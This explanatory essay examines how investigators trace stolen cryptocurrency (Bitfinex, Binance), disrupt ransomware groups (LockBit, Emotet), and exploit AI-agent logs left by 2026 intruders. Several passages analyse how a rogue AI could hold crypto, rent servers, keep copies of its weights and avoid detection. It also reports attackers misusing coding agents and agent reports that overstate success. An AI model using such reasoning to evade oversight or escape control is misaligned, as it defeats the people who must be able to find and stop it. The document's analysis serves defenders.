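Any long-running operation has to pay for servers, suppliers or staff. Cryptocurrency lets people do this without giving a bank their names, but most cryptocurrencies keep a permanent public record of every payment. In 2016 a hacker stole about 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex. American investigators found him nearly six years later, living in New York, and recovered most of the coins. In October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group within two days, and companies and police have since frozen nearly half the money, but the thieves remain out of reach.

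### How investigators follow coins

Bitcoin's ledger, the blockchain, lists every transfer since the currency began, with the sending and receiving addresses, the amount and the time. An address is like an account number with no name attached. Anyone who holds its private key, a long secret number, can spend the coins there. Thousands of computers keep copies of the ledger, so a thief cannot remove an entry.

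Tracing stolen coins usually goes like this:

1. The exchange tells investigators which addresses received the coins.
2. Investigators follow each onward transfer, often with help from a tracing firm. They need no warrant for this, because anyone can read the ledger.
3. They look for a transfer to a business that knows its customers, such as an exchange that makes KYC checks.
4. A court order to that business produces a name, or at least bank details and internet addresses.
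5. A search of the suspect's devices and online accounts may turn up the private keys.

Thieves can obscure the trail with mixing services like those AlphaBay offered, or by swapping one currency for another. Investigators then have several possible trails, each weaker evidence than a single clear one. But they can re-examine the same entries with better software years later, when the thief can no longer change how the transfers were made.

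### Bitfinex: a thief with a cloud account

According to the Justice Department's *Bitfinex Hacker Sentenced in Money Laundering Conspiracy Involving Billions in Stolen Cryptocurrency*, the thief, Ilya Lichtenstein, broke into the exchange's network and authorised more than 2,000 transactions, which sent 119,754 bitcoin to a wallet he controlled. He then deleted access credentials and log files from Bitfinex's computers that could have led the police to him, but he could not delete the transactions from the ledger.

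Like AlphaBay's founder, Lichtenstein became a more attractive target over time. The coins were worth $71 million when he stole them and $4.5 billion when police arrested him (Tucker, 2022). That increase gave an agency that might have given up on a $71 million theft good reason to persist.

He spent the money slowly. The Justice Department's *Two Arrested for Alleged Conspiracy to Launder $4.5 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency* reports that about 25,000 coins left his wallet over five years. At that rate, he would have needed almost nineteen more years to move the remaining 94,000. He opened accounts under invented names, used programs to automate transfers, and moved money through several exchanges and currencies. Some of it still arrived in financial accounts that he and his wife, Heather Morgan, controlled, and he had little choice about that if he wanted to spend it in New York.

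Investigators obtained search warrants for the couple's online accounts, including one where Lichtenstein stored files. The Block's *US government seizes $3.6 billion in bitcoin tied to 2016 hack* quotes an agent's statement that on 31 January 2022 officers decrypted a file there and found a list of 2,000 addresses with their private keys. The Record reported that almost all the addresses were directly linked to the hack. The next day the government took control of the coins, and a week later police arrested the couple in Manhattan. The government had recovered more than 94,000 bitcoin, then worth over $3.6 billion, about fifty times the value of the whole theft in 2016.

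Lichtenstein had to store the keys somewhere, because nobody can memorise 2,000 long random numbers and losing them would have meant losing the money. A copy with a cloud company would survive a house fire or a broken disk, but investigators could obtain it with a warrant. His encryption of the file presumably delayed them. AlphaBay's founder and DanaBot's administrators also depended on records that later helped the police.

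Lichtenstein and Morgan pleaded guilty in August 2023 to conspiracy to commit money laundering, and a judge sentenced Lichtenstein to five years in prison in November 2024. *Bitfinex hacker Ilya Lichtenstein was sentenced to 5 years in prison* (Paganini, 2024) reports his lawyer's claim that the authorities had by then recovered over 96% of the stolen funds with Lichtenstein's help. A defence lawyer has reason to pick a flattering figure, but the 2022 seizure had covered only about 79% of the coins, and a defendant awaiting sentence has something to gain by helping to find the rest. An arrest can therefore help the authorities recover money that tracing has missed.

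### Binance: $6.3 billion in one evening

On 29 October 2026, attackers emptied Binance's internet-connected wallets on ten blockchains, most of them in about 20 minutes, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). Binance puts its loss at $6.34 billion. The tracing firms TRM Labs and Elliptic put it at $6.36 billion and $6.43 billion, because they valued the coins differently.

Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, said the attackers had also used "a self-destruct mechanism" to destroy their tools and traces as they went (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). This made it harder for Binance to work out how they had got in, but it did not hide where the money had gone. That weekend the FBI published a list of addresses that held the money. The bureau attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, its name for a North Korean hacking campaign and the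 group behind it.

Part of the stolen money was in stablecoins, tokens that a company issues and promises to exchange for a fixed sum, usually one dollar. The issuer can block any wallet that holds its token. Tether froze $971 million of its stablecoin 37 minutes after the main sweep, and Circle froze $823 million of its own three minutes later. It is unclear why the thieves, who had planned the operation in great detail, left almost $1.8 billion in tokens that two companies could freeze. Perhaps they could not find buyers for that much in half an hour.

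News reports have used "frozen", "seized" and "recovered" almost interchangeably for this money, though the words describe different legal positions.

- **Frozen** money cannot move, but it still sits in the thief's wallet. By 20 November, Elliptic counted $2.85 billion as frozen or seized, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026).
- **Seized or restrained** money is under a court's authority. The Justice Department (2026) announced on 12 November that it had reached this point with more than $1.2 billion. This was part of the sum that companies had already frozen, as Greig (2026), in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*, explained.
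- **Forfeited** money belongs to the government, which can then return it to the victim. The Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) announced the start of a forfeiture case over $1.1 billion on 23 November. All of that is in Circle's stablecoin, USDC, according to Casiano (2026), in *US moves to recover over $1B in crypto*.
- **Returned** money is back with Binance. The exchange has not disclosed how much that is. One independent investigator estimated that about $32 million had been recovered, or 0.5% of the loss, and even this may still be locked in a protected wallet.

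The Justice Department's total of $2.9 billion combines money that was frozen, seized and returned. Binance announced in mid-November that it had replaced all the stolen assets from its own reserves and insurance funds, so the company bore the loss instead of its customers.

Elliptic found another $2.35 billion still in addresses linked to the theft, mostly in ether and bitcoin. Of this, 18,270 bitcoin in 19 addresses had not moved since the attack. Elliptic's two figures leave about $1.2 billion of its estimated total unaccounted for. Some of that has passed through services that obscure its origin, though price changes may explain part of the gap.

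### Who can stop a payment

Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, so nobody could freeze them as Tether and Circle froze their own tokens. Investigators tracing these coins have to wait until the thief deals with a business that can refuse the transaction.

| Who | What they can stop | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Stablecoin issuer | Any transfer of its own token, in anybody's wallet | Has to act before the thief swaps the token for another |
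| Exchange that holds customers' coins | Trades and withdrawals from an account | Has to recognise the deposit as stolen |
| Bank | Transfers and withdrawals of ordinary money | Sees the money late, perhaps under a company's name |
| Decentralised service, where software makes the trades | Often nothing, according to the people who run it | Some have emergency powers |
| Bitcoin or Ethereum network | Nothing, in ordinary practice | Police need the private key |

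It is hard to tell whether a service cannot intervene or prefers not to. After the theft, several platforms argued that they were decentralised and could not stop anyone from trading. But the Security Council of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, used its emergency powers to move the $32 million in stolen coins out of an address tied to the attack.

Blocking also depends on knowing which addresses to block, and the thieves tried to move the money faster than the list could be updated. In the first days they used about 12,000 wallets and shifted money to a new one every 25 seconds. Elliptic warned that a wallet that passes a check today may receive stolen funds a few hours later, so a static list soon goes out of date. By 20 November the count had passed 27,000 wallets and 90,000 transactions. On 18 November, Binance had won a worldwide freezing order from a court in Abu Dhabi.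 The order covers some 26,000 addresses and allows more to be added.

Elliptic's co-founder Tom Robinson described the laundering as "on autopilot" but thought ordinary automation under human oversight was a more likely explanation than an AI agent. Fixed programs are evidently enough to make tens of thousands of transfers. However, Elliptic noticed the regular timing they produced. A more irregular method might have avoided this pattern but been slower.

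### From coins to goods

The same North Korean group stole about $1.5 billion ($1.4 billion according to Greig) from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. According to TRM Labs, the thieves laundered at least $160 million, about 11% of the total, within 48 hours, a pace that alarmed observers. But "laundered" here means that the coins had passed through services meant to hide their origin. The thieves could not yet pay a supplier with them.

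Thieves can spend stolen coins only if someone accepts them. A seller who takes them risks having them frozen, a large exchange may refuse them, and a bank will ask where the money came from. Larger sums are harder to spend because few buyers can absorb hundreds of millions of dollars and big trades draw attention. Between 17 and 20 November, the Binance thieves emptied five of their nine largest ether wallets, which held about $860 million. They sent most of this to new addresses and converted only about $70 million into bitcoin. Three weeks after the theft, Elliptic saw few signs that anyone had turned the proceeds into usable cash.

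The thieves can pay someone else to launder the money. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who has spent years following North Korean hackers, told Greig that TraderTraitor hands its money almost at once to Chinese launderers, for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the risk of a freeze. If he is right, people who think they see North Korea moving money on the ledger "are actually just watching Chinese launderers."

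Freezing still hurts the thieves under such an arrangement, because it lowers the price they can get. Suppose a launderer expects freezes to take 30% of the coins he accepts and wants to keep a fifth of what remains. He can pay at most 56 cents for each stolen dollar (0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56). If he expects to lose 60%, he can pay only 32 cents. Freezing therefore reduces the income from theft even if nobody catches the thief. It is unlikely to stop a group that steals billions, since even at 32 cents the group would receive $320 million for each billion stolen.

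The ledger may also become less useful as the money spreads. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, thought the thieves had moved about half of the Binance money so many times that recovering more would be "incredibly difficult". She said this within days of the theft, before Elliptic reported that billions remained in addresses it could identify. Identifying those addresses may not lead to a quick recovery, since Lichtenstein's were visible for years before anyone could take the coins from them.

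### The protection of a state

Investigators named TraderTraitor far sooner than they named Lichtenstein, but the group has suffered much less for it. Lichtenstein lived where American agents could arrest him, while TraderTraitor's hackers work for the North Korean government, which would have to hand them over. DanaBot's accused leaders also benefit from living in a country that has not handed them over, but North Korea goes further because the state itself receives the stolen money. US officials have repeatedly called such thefts a major source of funding for its weapons programmes, according to Radcliffe in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*.

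Publicly naming TraderTraitor helps exchanges decide whom to refuse, but there is little sign that it deters the group. The FBI blamed the group for the Bybit theft, and later for stealing nearly $300 million from the company KelpDAO in April 2026. The Binance theft came six months after that. The tracing firm Chainalysis counts more than $13 billion in losses to suspected North Korean hackers from 2021 through 2026, and the average reported loss per attack rose from $50 million to $185 million over that period.

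A state's protection also lets a thief wait before spending stolen coins. Most of the Bitfinex coins sat untouched for nearly six years while their value multiplied, and Lichtenstein lost them because police could search his accounts. The 18,270 bitcoin stolen from Binance could sit for just as long. If the keys are on a computer in Pyongyang, American police cannot seize them with a warrant, and the thieves can try to spend the coins whenever tracing firms have lost interest or a new service offers a way to launder them.

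The protection does not extend to computers the hackers use abroad. On the day it announced the $1.2 billion seizure, the Justice Department disclosed that it had seized cloud infrastructure behind FaceStealer, a separate North Korean scheme that had brought in more than $400 million over 18 months. FaceStealer's operators lured people into fake video meetings and tricked them into installing malware. The FBI used a warrant to obtain more than 900 webcam recordings of victims, and agents contacted many of the people in them. If Lichtenstein had lived in North Korea but kept his keys with the same cloud company, the FBI could not have arrested him, but it might still have recovered the coins.

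Comparing two thefts cannot isolate the effect of a state protecting the thief. The thefts are ten years apart, and the stablecoins that made a freeze possible within 40 minutes were a small business in 2016. One thief was a man helped by his wife, and the other was a practised organisation. The cases do show fairly clearly that the type of coin affected what happened to it. Tether and Circle could freeze their tokens without knowing where the thieves lived. With bitcoin and ether, investigators needed the keys, so it mattered a great deal whether they could search the thief.

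### Money held by an AI

An AI that had acquired cryptocurrency could hold it without passing an identity check, since holding it requires only a private key, which is a number. Like TraderTraitor's hackers, the AI would be beyond arrest, but it would have no government to turn its coins into goods and no territory where its computers were safe from seizure.

A rogue AI would have to keep its keys on some machine, as Lichtenstein did. If several copies of the AI shared one wallet, each copy that could spend the money would need access to the key, so whoever captured a single machine might be able to take all of it, which is another form of correlated failure. Separate wallets would limit the loss, but the copies would then have to send each other money, and investigators could use those transfers on the ledger to connect the copies.

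The amount also matters. Companies and several police agencies acted within minutes when $6.3 billion was at stake, but they would be unlikely to do so for a few thousand dollars. Even an AI that needed $1 million worth of computing would have to launder far less than the Bybit thieves, who laundered $160 million in two days. The freezes in the Binance case are therefore good evidence that a vast sum is easier to steal than to use, but weak evidence that investigators could stop an AI from renting a few servers with a modest sum.

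But if investigators can trace a payment for a rented server to the hosting company, the company can look up which machine the customer bought and switch it off. Payment records led investigators to Lichtenstein himself, and similar records could lead them to the hardware an AI runs on, as long as someone has identified the AI's wallet and thinks the sum is worth following.

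## LockBit: a group that was exposed and returned

LockBit is a ransomware group that has been exposed three times. Police took over its servers in February 2024 and named its alleged leader that May. A year later, an unknown hacker published its database. LockBit was still announcing new victims in September 2026, though far fewer than at its peak.

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can charge for the key. LockBit's attackers copied the files before encrypting them and threatened to post them on the group's "leak site" if the victim did not pay. Like DanaBot, LockBit was a service. A core team wrote the malware and ran the websites, while affiliates broke into companies and negotiated with them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian National with Developing and Operating LockBit Ransomware*, the affiliate kept 80% of each ransom and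 the developer 20%. Prosecutors count more than 2,500 victims in at least 120 countries since September 2019, and at least $500 million in ransoms. The UK government puts the sum extorted at over $1 billion.

### Ten days in February 2024

On 20 February 2024, the National Crime Agency announced in *International investigation disrupts the world's most harmful cyber crime group* that it had infiltrated LockBit's network and taken control of its services. It held the system that affiliates used to build attacks, the leak site, the platform's source code and more than 1,000 keys for unlocking victims' files. Eurojust (2024) added that authorities had taken down 34 servers in eight countries, arrested two people in Poland and Ukraine, and frozen more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts.

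The British officers kept the leak site online at first. They redesigned it and spent a week posting articles there about LockBit itself, according to the National Crime Agency's page *Operation Cronos*.

The group returned within a week. On 25 February Krebs on Security reported that LockBit was regrouping and threatening to publish files stolen from Fulton County, Georgia. LockBit claimed the files included papers from the county's prosecution of Donald Trump. Four days later it removed the county's name from its new site and said that officials had paid, which they denied. Security experts told Krebs on Security that LockBit was probably bluffing, and had lost most of its stolen data when police seized the servers.

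A gang can put up a new leak site in days, but LockBit's stolen files had taken many separate break-ins to collect. Without those files, the group had little to threaten Fulton County with.

### The leader's name

On 7 May 2024, US prosecutors unsealed 26 charges against Dmitry Khoroshev, a 31-year-old from Voronezh, Russia. They allege that he created LockBit, ran it under the name LockBitSupp and personally received at least $100 million. No court has tried the case. According to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, LockBitSupp had once offered $10 million to anyone who could reveal his identity. The US government offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction, and Britain, Australia and the United States imposed sanctions on him.

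Prosecutors also allege that after the February seizure Khoroshev contacted the police and offered his services in return for his competitors' identities. According to remarks released by the U.S. Department of Justice, he allegedly asked, "Give me the names of my enemies." If the account is accurate, he still thought he could use exposure against others after police had used it against him.

### What the affiliates learned

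Affiliates had to trust LockBit to keep their identities secret and to supply decryption keys that worked, since victims stop paying if their files stay locked. Victims had to believe that LockBit would delete their data after they paid. SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026) describes the attack on this trust as a deliberate part of the operation, which is why the police used LockBit's own site to publish what they found.

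They had plenty to publish from the seized servers, which still held the data of victims who had paid. Some paying victims had received keys that failed, and neither LockBit nor the affiliate had helped them. After an attack on a children's hospital in December 2022, LockBitSupp apologised publicly and said the affiliate responsible was no longer in the programme. The records showed that this affiliate stayed until the seizure, built 127 attacks and collected several ransoms.

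The police also had a list of 194 affiliates. The agency counted 75 who never negotiated with a victim and another 39 who negotiated but apparently received nothing. Up to 114 affiliates (59%) had therefore paid to join LockBit and made themselves police targets without earning any money. That figure probably deterred recruits more than the news that some servers were gone.

By May 2024 the agency counted 69 active affiliates. The drop from 194 looks steeper than it was, because the earlier count includes everyone the police had identified up to February, some of whom may have left long before. But the agency judged that the remaining affiliates were less skilled and did less damage.

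### The third exposure

In early May 2025, a hacker replaced LockBit's control panels with the message "Don't do crime, CRIME IS BAD xoxo from Prague" and a link to the group's database, according to Arete's *LockBit Ransomware Group Suffers Data Breach*. The records ran from 18 December 2024 to 29 April 2025. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) uses them to examine the group that had re-formed after the police operation.

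The database listed 75 users, of whom LockBit had tagged 62 "newbie" and five "verified". At least seven had usernames similar to those of affiliates from before the seizure. The number of returning affiliates may be higher, since anyone on the police's list had reason to choose a new name. Even so, LockBit seems to have rebuilt largely with beginners, some of whom it recruited through a cheap $777 entry scheme.

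Fifteen months after the police broke into LockBit, its security had not improved much either. It kept logs that were probably meant to reveal attacks on its platform, but it stored its members' passwords as plain text, and some were as easy to guess as "Lockbit123". A group that has just been caught has good reason to be careful, but it also has to rebuild quickly, with less experienced people and a damaged reputation.

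### How much of LockBit came back

Outsiders can't count a ransomware group's attacks directly, so the most accurate figures for LockBit come from the servers that police seized. These recorded more than 7,000 attacks built between June 2022 and February 2024, and at least 2,110 victims who entered some kind of negotiation, or roughly 100 a month. The 2025 leak contains 208 negotiation chats from a little over four months, or about 48 a month, and in many of them the victim never replied. If the leaked panel was the only one LockBit had, its monthly negotiations had fallen by more than half.

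Two other measures support this. The National Crime Agency found in May 2024 that average monthly LockBit attacks in the UK had dropped by 73% since the seizure. The tracing firm Chainalysis, whose report Castaño and colleagues cite, found that LockBit's revenue fell by almost 80%. Revenue is hard for a gang to exaggerate because ransom payments appear on a public ledger.

The leak sites are the best continuous record of the years since. Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues used the victims named there to study the effects of several kinds of police intervention. But victims who pay quickly may never appear, and a gang can invent or repeat entries. LockBit did this in 2024, when it listed old victims as new and took credit for attacks made with other groups' ransomware. LockBit's share of all listings reached 35.8% in the month police named Khoroshev, according to ReliaQuest, and dropped in June.

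LockBit launched version 5.0 on a criminal forum in September 2025 and required new affiliates to deposit about $500 in bitcoin. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) found that listings doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and ranked LockBit fourth among all groups. The counts in CYFIRMA's *Tracking Ransomware* (2026) suggest that the recovery did not last into the summer.

| Period | LockBit's listings | All groups' listings | LockBit's share | Source |
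|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2024 | – | – | 20–30% | Check Point Research |
| October–December 2025 | 79 | 2,416 | 3.3% | Check Point Research |
| January–March 2026 | 163 | 2,122 | 7.7% | Check Point Research |
| July 2026 | 14 | 885 | 1.6% | CYFIRMA |
| August 2026 | 18 | 1,046 | 1.7% | CYFIRMA |

The listings come in bursts, so a single month's count can be misleading. IntelFusions' *LockBit leads a four-fold jump in Dutch leak-site listings* (2026) counted 26 and 33 new names in consecutive weeks of June, more than in July and August together. Between 31 August and 4 September it counted nine, including a Dutch doctors' practice.

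Some of these claims may be false. In August LockBit claimed that it had stolen data from US Bank and gave the company fourteen days to pay. The bank had found no sign of unauthorised access, according to SC Media's *US Bank investigates LockBit ransomware claims of data breach* (2026).

A smaller share of LockBit's listed victims are now American. The US share fell from more than half to 21% in early 2026, followed by Italy and Brazil. Check Point Research suspects that LockBit is avoiding the countries that pursue ransomware gangs hardest, though it may have attracted affiliates from elsewhere. The US sanctions on Khoroshev are another possible reason. Arete expected them to discourage victims from paying, which would make those victims worth less to affiliates.

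### Where the affiliates went

Ransomware as a whole did not shrink when LockBit did. All groups together listed 977 victims in the first quarter of 2024 and 2,122 in the first quarter of 2026. Tim Mitchell, a researcher at the security company Secureworks, told Computer Weekly that LockBit's affiliates had joined new schemes or begun working independently.

A former LockBit affiliate known as Hastalamuerte later joined a rival called Qilin. He left after a dispute over an unpaid commission of about $48,000 and founded his own group, The Gentlemen. The group listed 166 victims in the first quarter of 2026, three more than LockBit.

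*Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, by Smeets, MacColl and colleagues, separates a police operation's effect on one group from its effect on the whole criminal market. Operation Cronos did well against LockBit but achieved much less against the market, because it took away the affiliates' supplier but left most of the affiliates free, with their skills and sometimes with access to networks they had already broken into.

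### Emotet's slower return

Emotet was a botnet whose operators sold other criminals, including ransomware gangs, access to infected computers. An international police operation took over its servers in January 2021. That April, the police used the servers to send an update that removed Emotet from the computers still connecting to them. Emotet was back by November, after the operators of TrickBot, a botnet they had worked with before, installed it on computers they already controlled.

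LockBit returned in days and Emotet in ten months, probably because the police had cleaned the infected machines that were Emotet's product. Emotet's operators had to infect new machines or borrow someone else's, whereas LockBit needed a website and some affiliates with break-ins under way. An AI running on thousands of hijacked computers would be in Emotet's position if defenders cleaned them all at once, while an AI with a few rented servers might replace them nearly as fast as LockBit replaced its site.

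### Interruption or elimination

Both groups kept the people and the software they needed to start again. By May 2024 US prosecutors had charged six alleged LockBit members, two of whom were in custody. *Analysis of Counter-Ransomware Activities in 2024* (BushidoToken, 2025) counts LockBit's main developer among those arrested that year. SecurityWeek reported that authorities also named an affiliate, Ryzhenkov, who had built more than 60 attacks and demanded at least $100 million. LockBit nevertheless released another version in 2025, so somebody who could maintain the code was still free.

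Like DanaBot's accused leaders, Khoroshev is based in Russia. According to Duo's *One Month Post-Disruption, LockBit’s Reputational Damage Key*, Allan Liska of the security company Recorded Future thought the police had no chance of closing LockBit entirely without Russia's help. Yet exposure sometimes seems to be enough to shut a group down without an arrest. In January 2026 Interpol put the alleged operator of Devman, a smaller ransomware group, on its wanted list, and by early February all three of Devman's leak sites were offline. Devman may have had other troubles, and its operator could reappear under a new name.

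The police could study LockBit's platform after seizing its source code, but they could not delete the copies its developers kept elsewhere. The same would be true of an AI's weights. People still had to modify LockBit's surviving code, run the servers and recruit affiliates. A copy of a capable model might do much of that work itself once someone, or another copy, had started running it.

LockBit had the most trouble replacing its affiliates. It could still offer them an 80% share and a newer program, but experienced affiliates could join rival groups and had seen that the police had their names. An AI whose copies did all the work would have no such partners to lose, but one that paid people to rent servers or move money would depend on their trust, as LockBit did with its affiliates. Those people would have more to fear from the police than the AI would.

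## Intruders of 2026 whose AI agents kept the evidence

AlphaBay, DanaBot and LockBit kept records because many people had to work together. In 2026 some intruders who apparently worked alone left records at least as detailed, because AI agents did much of the work and the agents' software saved a transcript of it. One of these intruders broke into at least 14 companies with little skill of his own. Researchers recovered more than 1,000 of his sessions, including one in which he asked the agent to edit his CV.

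### An intruder on somebody else's server

The attacker used two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The models run on the companies' computers, but the program that carries out the models' commands runs on a machine the user chooses and stores its records there.

One attacker ran his AI agents on a server he had broken into. According to OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June 2026, the server belonged to a friend of the researchers, who downloaded the attacker's working directory before cleaning up the machine. If the attacker had only relayed his traffic through the server, its owner might have learned little more than which computers he connected to. Because he ran the agents there, the owner got his prompts, the tools he used, the models' written reasoning and the requests they had blocked.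 There were so many sessions that OALABS had Claude write a program to help sort through them.

His instructions were often vague, and Claude worked out the rest. After each successful break-in, it drafted a report on how it had gained access and what the stolen data might be worth in dollars, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). One report, titled "Goldmine", ranked the companies by projected value. These reports gave investigators written evidence of what he wanted, which they usually have to infer from what an intruder took. Nothing in the logs confirms that he sold the data or stole any money.

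He revealed his identity in two sessions. In the first, his CV contained his full name, location, education and LinkedIn profile. In the second, he suspected that someone had broken into one of his own machines, and he confirmed his home internet address while investigating with the agent. From these details and other evidence, the researchers concluded that he was probably a young man in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia.

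Kalinkin, the alleged DanaBot salesman, had made much the same mistake by using one computer for both the malware and his personal accounts. An agent makes this mistake easier to repeat because the same program is useful for both a break-in and personal tasks such as editing a CV.

### A stolen agent and its previous owner

The copy of Claude Code found on a server the attacker controlled had belonged to a software developer. File dates showed that it had been in use for months before the break-in, and its oldest sessions were about website design. The attacker broke into the developer's machine on 2 February 2026 and copied everything on it to the server two weeks later. OALABS Research could date these events because he had used Claude in the break-in and the agent's logs recorded it. His directory also held compressed archives of other people's Claude installations, which suggests that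 he stole agents regularly.

A stolen agent runs on an account in someone else's name, so the provider doesn't see the thief's name. In this case, that also made the evidence harder to interpret, because the developer and the thief had both used the same installation. A CV found in its logs could in principle have been the developer's. Investigators needed the dates, and independent details such as the home address, to tell the two users apart.

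The case exposed the attacker and interrupted his work on one server. He had at least one other server and a supply of stolen agents, so he could have carried on elsewhere. Help Net Security reported no arrest.

### Folders left open to the internet

In other cases no break-in was needed, because the operators had left an "open directory", a web server that lists its files to anyone who visits the address.

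The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* describes an April 2026 case involving more than 13,000 files. The intruder had scanned millions of websites for a known flaw, and his logs confirmed over 900 successful break-ins. Transcripts showed that he used Claude Code to understand, repair and document his scanning program. Whenever the program got into a site, it sent a message to a Telegram chat through a bot. The scripts contained the bot's access key, which let the investigators look up the chat's members. The chat had two, the bot and one human account with a public username.

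That gave them only a pseudonym, but it tied the whole operation to one person. The operator had also used variations on "bissa" for his scanner, bots and online storage, much as AlphaBay's founder kept the name alpha02. The storage history went back to September 2025. The investigators informed the police and warned all the major victims.

A few months later the security company CloudSEK found that a Chinese-speaking criminal who directed several AI agents from his phone had published his entire home folder. Panwar, who wrote up the case, counted 142,262 files. Most of the activity took place between 10 and 28 July 2026. The files included 12,048 records of compromised WordPress installations on 8,996 websites. While connecting his agents to Telegram, the operator exposed the live access key for his own bot in a session, and it was saved in the transcript. Other files led to a second server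 he controlled.

This man was developing a command channel that would publish orders on a public blockchain, so that his malware could still receive them if police seized his servers. Panwar found that the man had run the channel only on his own machine. Most of the cryptocurrency keys in his folder came from a database that an unrelated phishing operation had left unprotected.

The security company Gambit Security recovered a similar record of an intruder's conversations with AI after the breach of nine Mexican government agencies.

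*Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's security research group, Talos, draws on a collection of such files. Talos based the study on the observation that "actors make mistakes and chatbots leave artifacts." Nick Biasini, one of the group's technical leaders, told Axios for *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* that the hackers had exposed the material themselves through lapses in operational security.

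The people in the collection vary widely in skill. One barely understood the attack software that the model was writing for him, though he seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. A Turkish speaker ran mining software on hundreds of other people's machines. Among the more skilled, the operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus ran several campaigns, mostly in Southeast Asia, with almost no human involvement.

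Talos found names in few of the files, but most contained some clue to the operator's identity. In one case the conversations were missing, but the operator's standing instructions to the agent had survived. They described the operation's purpose, and the operator had written his own notes in French. In another case the folder names contained a username. Either detail could help an investigator a lot in narrowing a list of suspects, but would be of little use without such a list.

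### Why agents leave so much behind

People who break into computers have always left traces on the machines they use, such as a list of recently typed commands, but an agent records much more. According to *Lab Notes* (2026), a forensic examination of Claude Code, the program saves a transcript of every session by default, with the time, the exact command, its full output and the folder in which it ran. The transcript also includes the user's requests, which show what the user wanted.

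These files exist because a language model begins a new session with no memory of the last one, so a job that takes weeks needs written notes. The notes have to make sense to an agent that knows nothing about the job, which means an investigator can also use them. *Rhysida Ransomware Affiliate Used an AI Coding Agent to Run Live Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) describes another CloudSEK discovery. An affiliate of the Rhysida ransomware gang kept files of tasks, facts and progress for each project, so that every new session could start where the previous one had stopped. CloudSEK found the files in an open directory, along with stolen data from organisations in several parts of the world.

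An AI without an operator would have the same problem. If it had to work for weeks, it would need notes on what it had done, which accounts it held and where its other copies were. Anyone who captured the machine could read those notes.

| Record | Why the operator wants it | What investigators can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcripts | To resume a job or see what went wrong | Commands, results, times and the stated purpose |
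| Standing instructions and progress notes | To avoid explaining the job again | Aims, targets, working language, plans |
| Reports on victims | To find out what the agent achieved | Who the victims are, what the intruder took, what he thought it was worth |
| Stored logins and keys | To let the agent work without asking | Accounts, bots and servers to trace |

SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) lists what the folders of Claude Code and Codex may hold, including access tokens, account identifiers and keys for cloud services. Anyone who copies such a folder may be able to act as its owner, which is presumably why the Addis Ababa attacker collected them. Investigators can use the same files to find out which accounts to ask a provider about.

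### More work than one person can protect

Agents also let people run operations that they don't know how to secure. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes individuals who each kept up attacks on many victims, which a year earlier would have taken many skilled people. A gang of that size might have included someone to look after the servers, as AlphaBay had a security administrator. A lone operator with a set of agents gets much of a team's output but has no colleague to catch mistakes such as leaving the home folder public.

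In principle the operator could ask an agent to check. The man in Panwar's case did scan his second server for security flaws, and that server had been set up with the same open listing. Talos found that the Turkish speaker also left credentials exposed and did little to keep the parts of his operation separate, although AI apparently helped make up for his uneven programming skills. He asked the model for help when something stopped working, but a folder still works normally for its owner when it is open to the public.

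Some of the carelessness comes from the software's default settings. ARTEX is a free program that uses AI agents to carry out attacks, and is meant for testing a network's defences. *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026), by two researchers at the cloud security company Wiz, reports that ARTEX's control page was open to the internet by default and that many operators never locked it down. It describes "a trend of poor operational security" among users of such programs.

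The control page also has the same small icon in every version, so anyone who scans the internet can look for it. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers using this method found 8,427 exposed control pages between 1 June and 24 November. Of these, 90% first appeared after ARTEX's developer withdrew the code on 8 October. This is another correlated failure, since thousands of unconnected people became easy to find because they had all downloaded the same program.

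Many of the 8,427 exposed control pages belong to researchers and authorised testers, and a page that moves to a new address is counted twice, so the figure is not a count of criminals. Half of the pages stayed reachable for eight days or less, so an investigator often had about a week to see what was on a particular server. An investigator who finds a page still has to work out who is using it.

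### How far to trust an agent's log

Transcripts are imperfect evidence because the agent's reports are summaries by a model that was trying to complete a task, and they can overstate its success. Panwar therefore counted a breach as confirmed only if the folder held data that the operator had obtained. About 34 of the targeted thefts met that standard, in addition to the WordPress sites.

The user's intent also matters. *Lab Notes* points out that people often give an agent broad permission at the start and may not review each action, so they can be responsible for things they never knew about. Lack of knowledge would not help someone who told an agent to break into a company and then asked what the data was worth. It might help someone whose agent exceeded its instructions, and prosecutors would then have to rely more on the user's prompts than on the commands the agent ran.

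Finally, the records go out of date, because a bot key or server address in a transcript is useful only until the operator changes it. By the time Panwar published, the server with the open home folder was unreachable, and the second server no longer showed the services that had linked it to the operator. The operator may have noticed that someone else had accessed his files, or the hosting company may have given the address to another customer. CloudSEK had already made its copy, so these changes did not affect it.

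### The careful users of the same tools

All this evidence arguably comes from careless people. Researchers who search the internet for open folders find only operators who leave them open, and Talos built its study from mistakes. Anyone who runs the same agents on a properly closed machine appears in none of these collections. The ARTEX count has the same gap, because a scan can't detect a control page that its owner has closed to the internet. Nobody knows how many such users there are. The evidence on human criminals is also limited to failures that became known.

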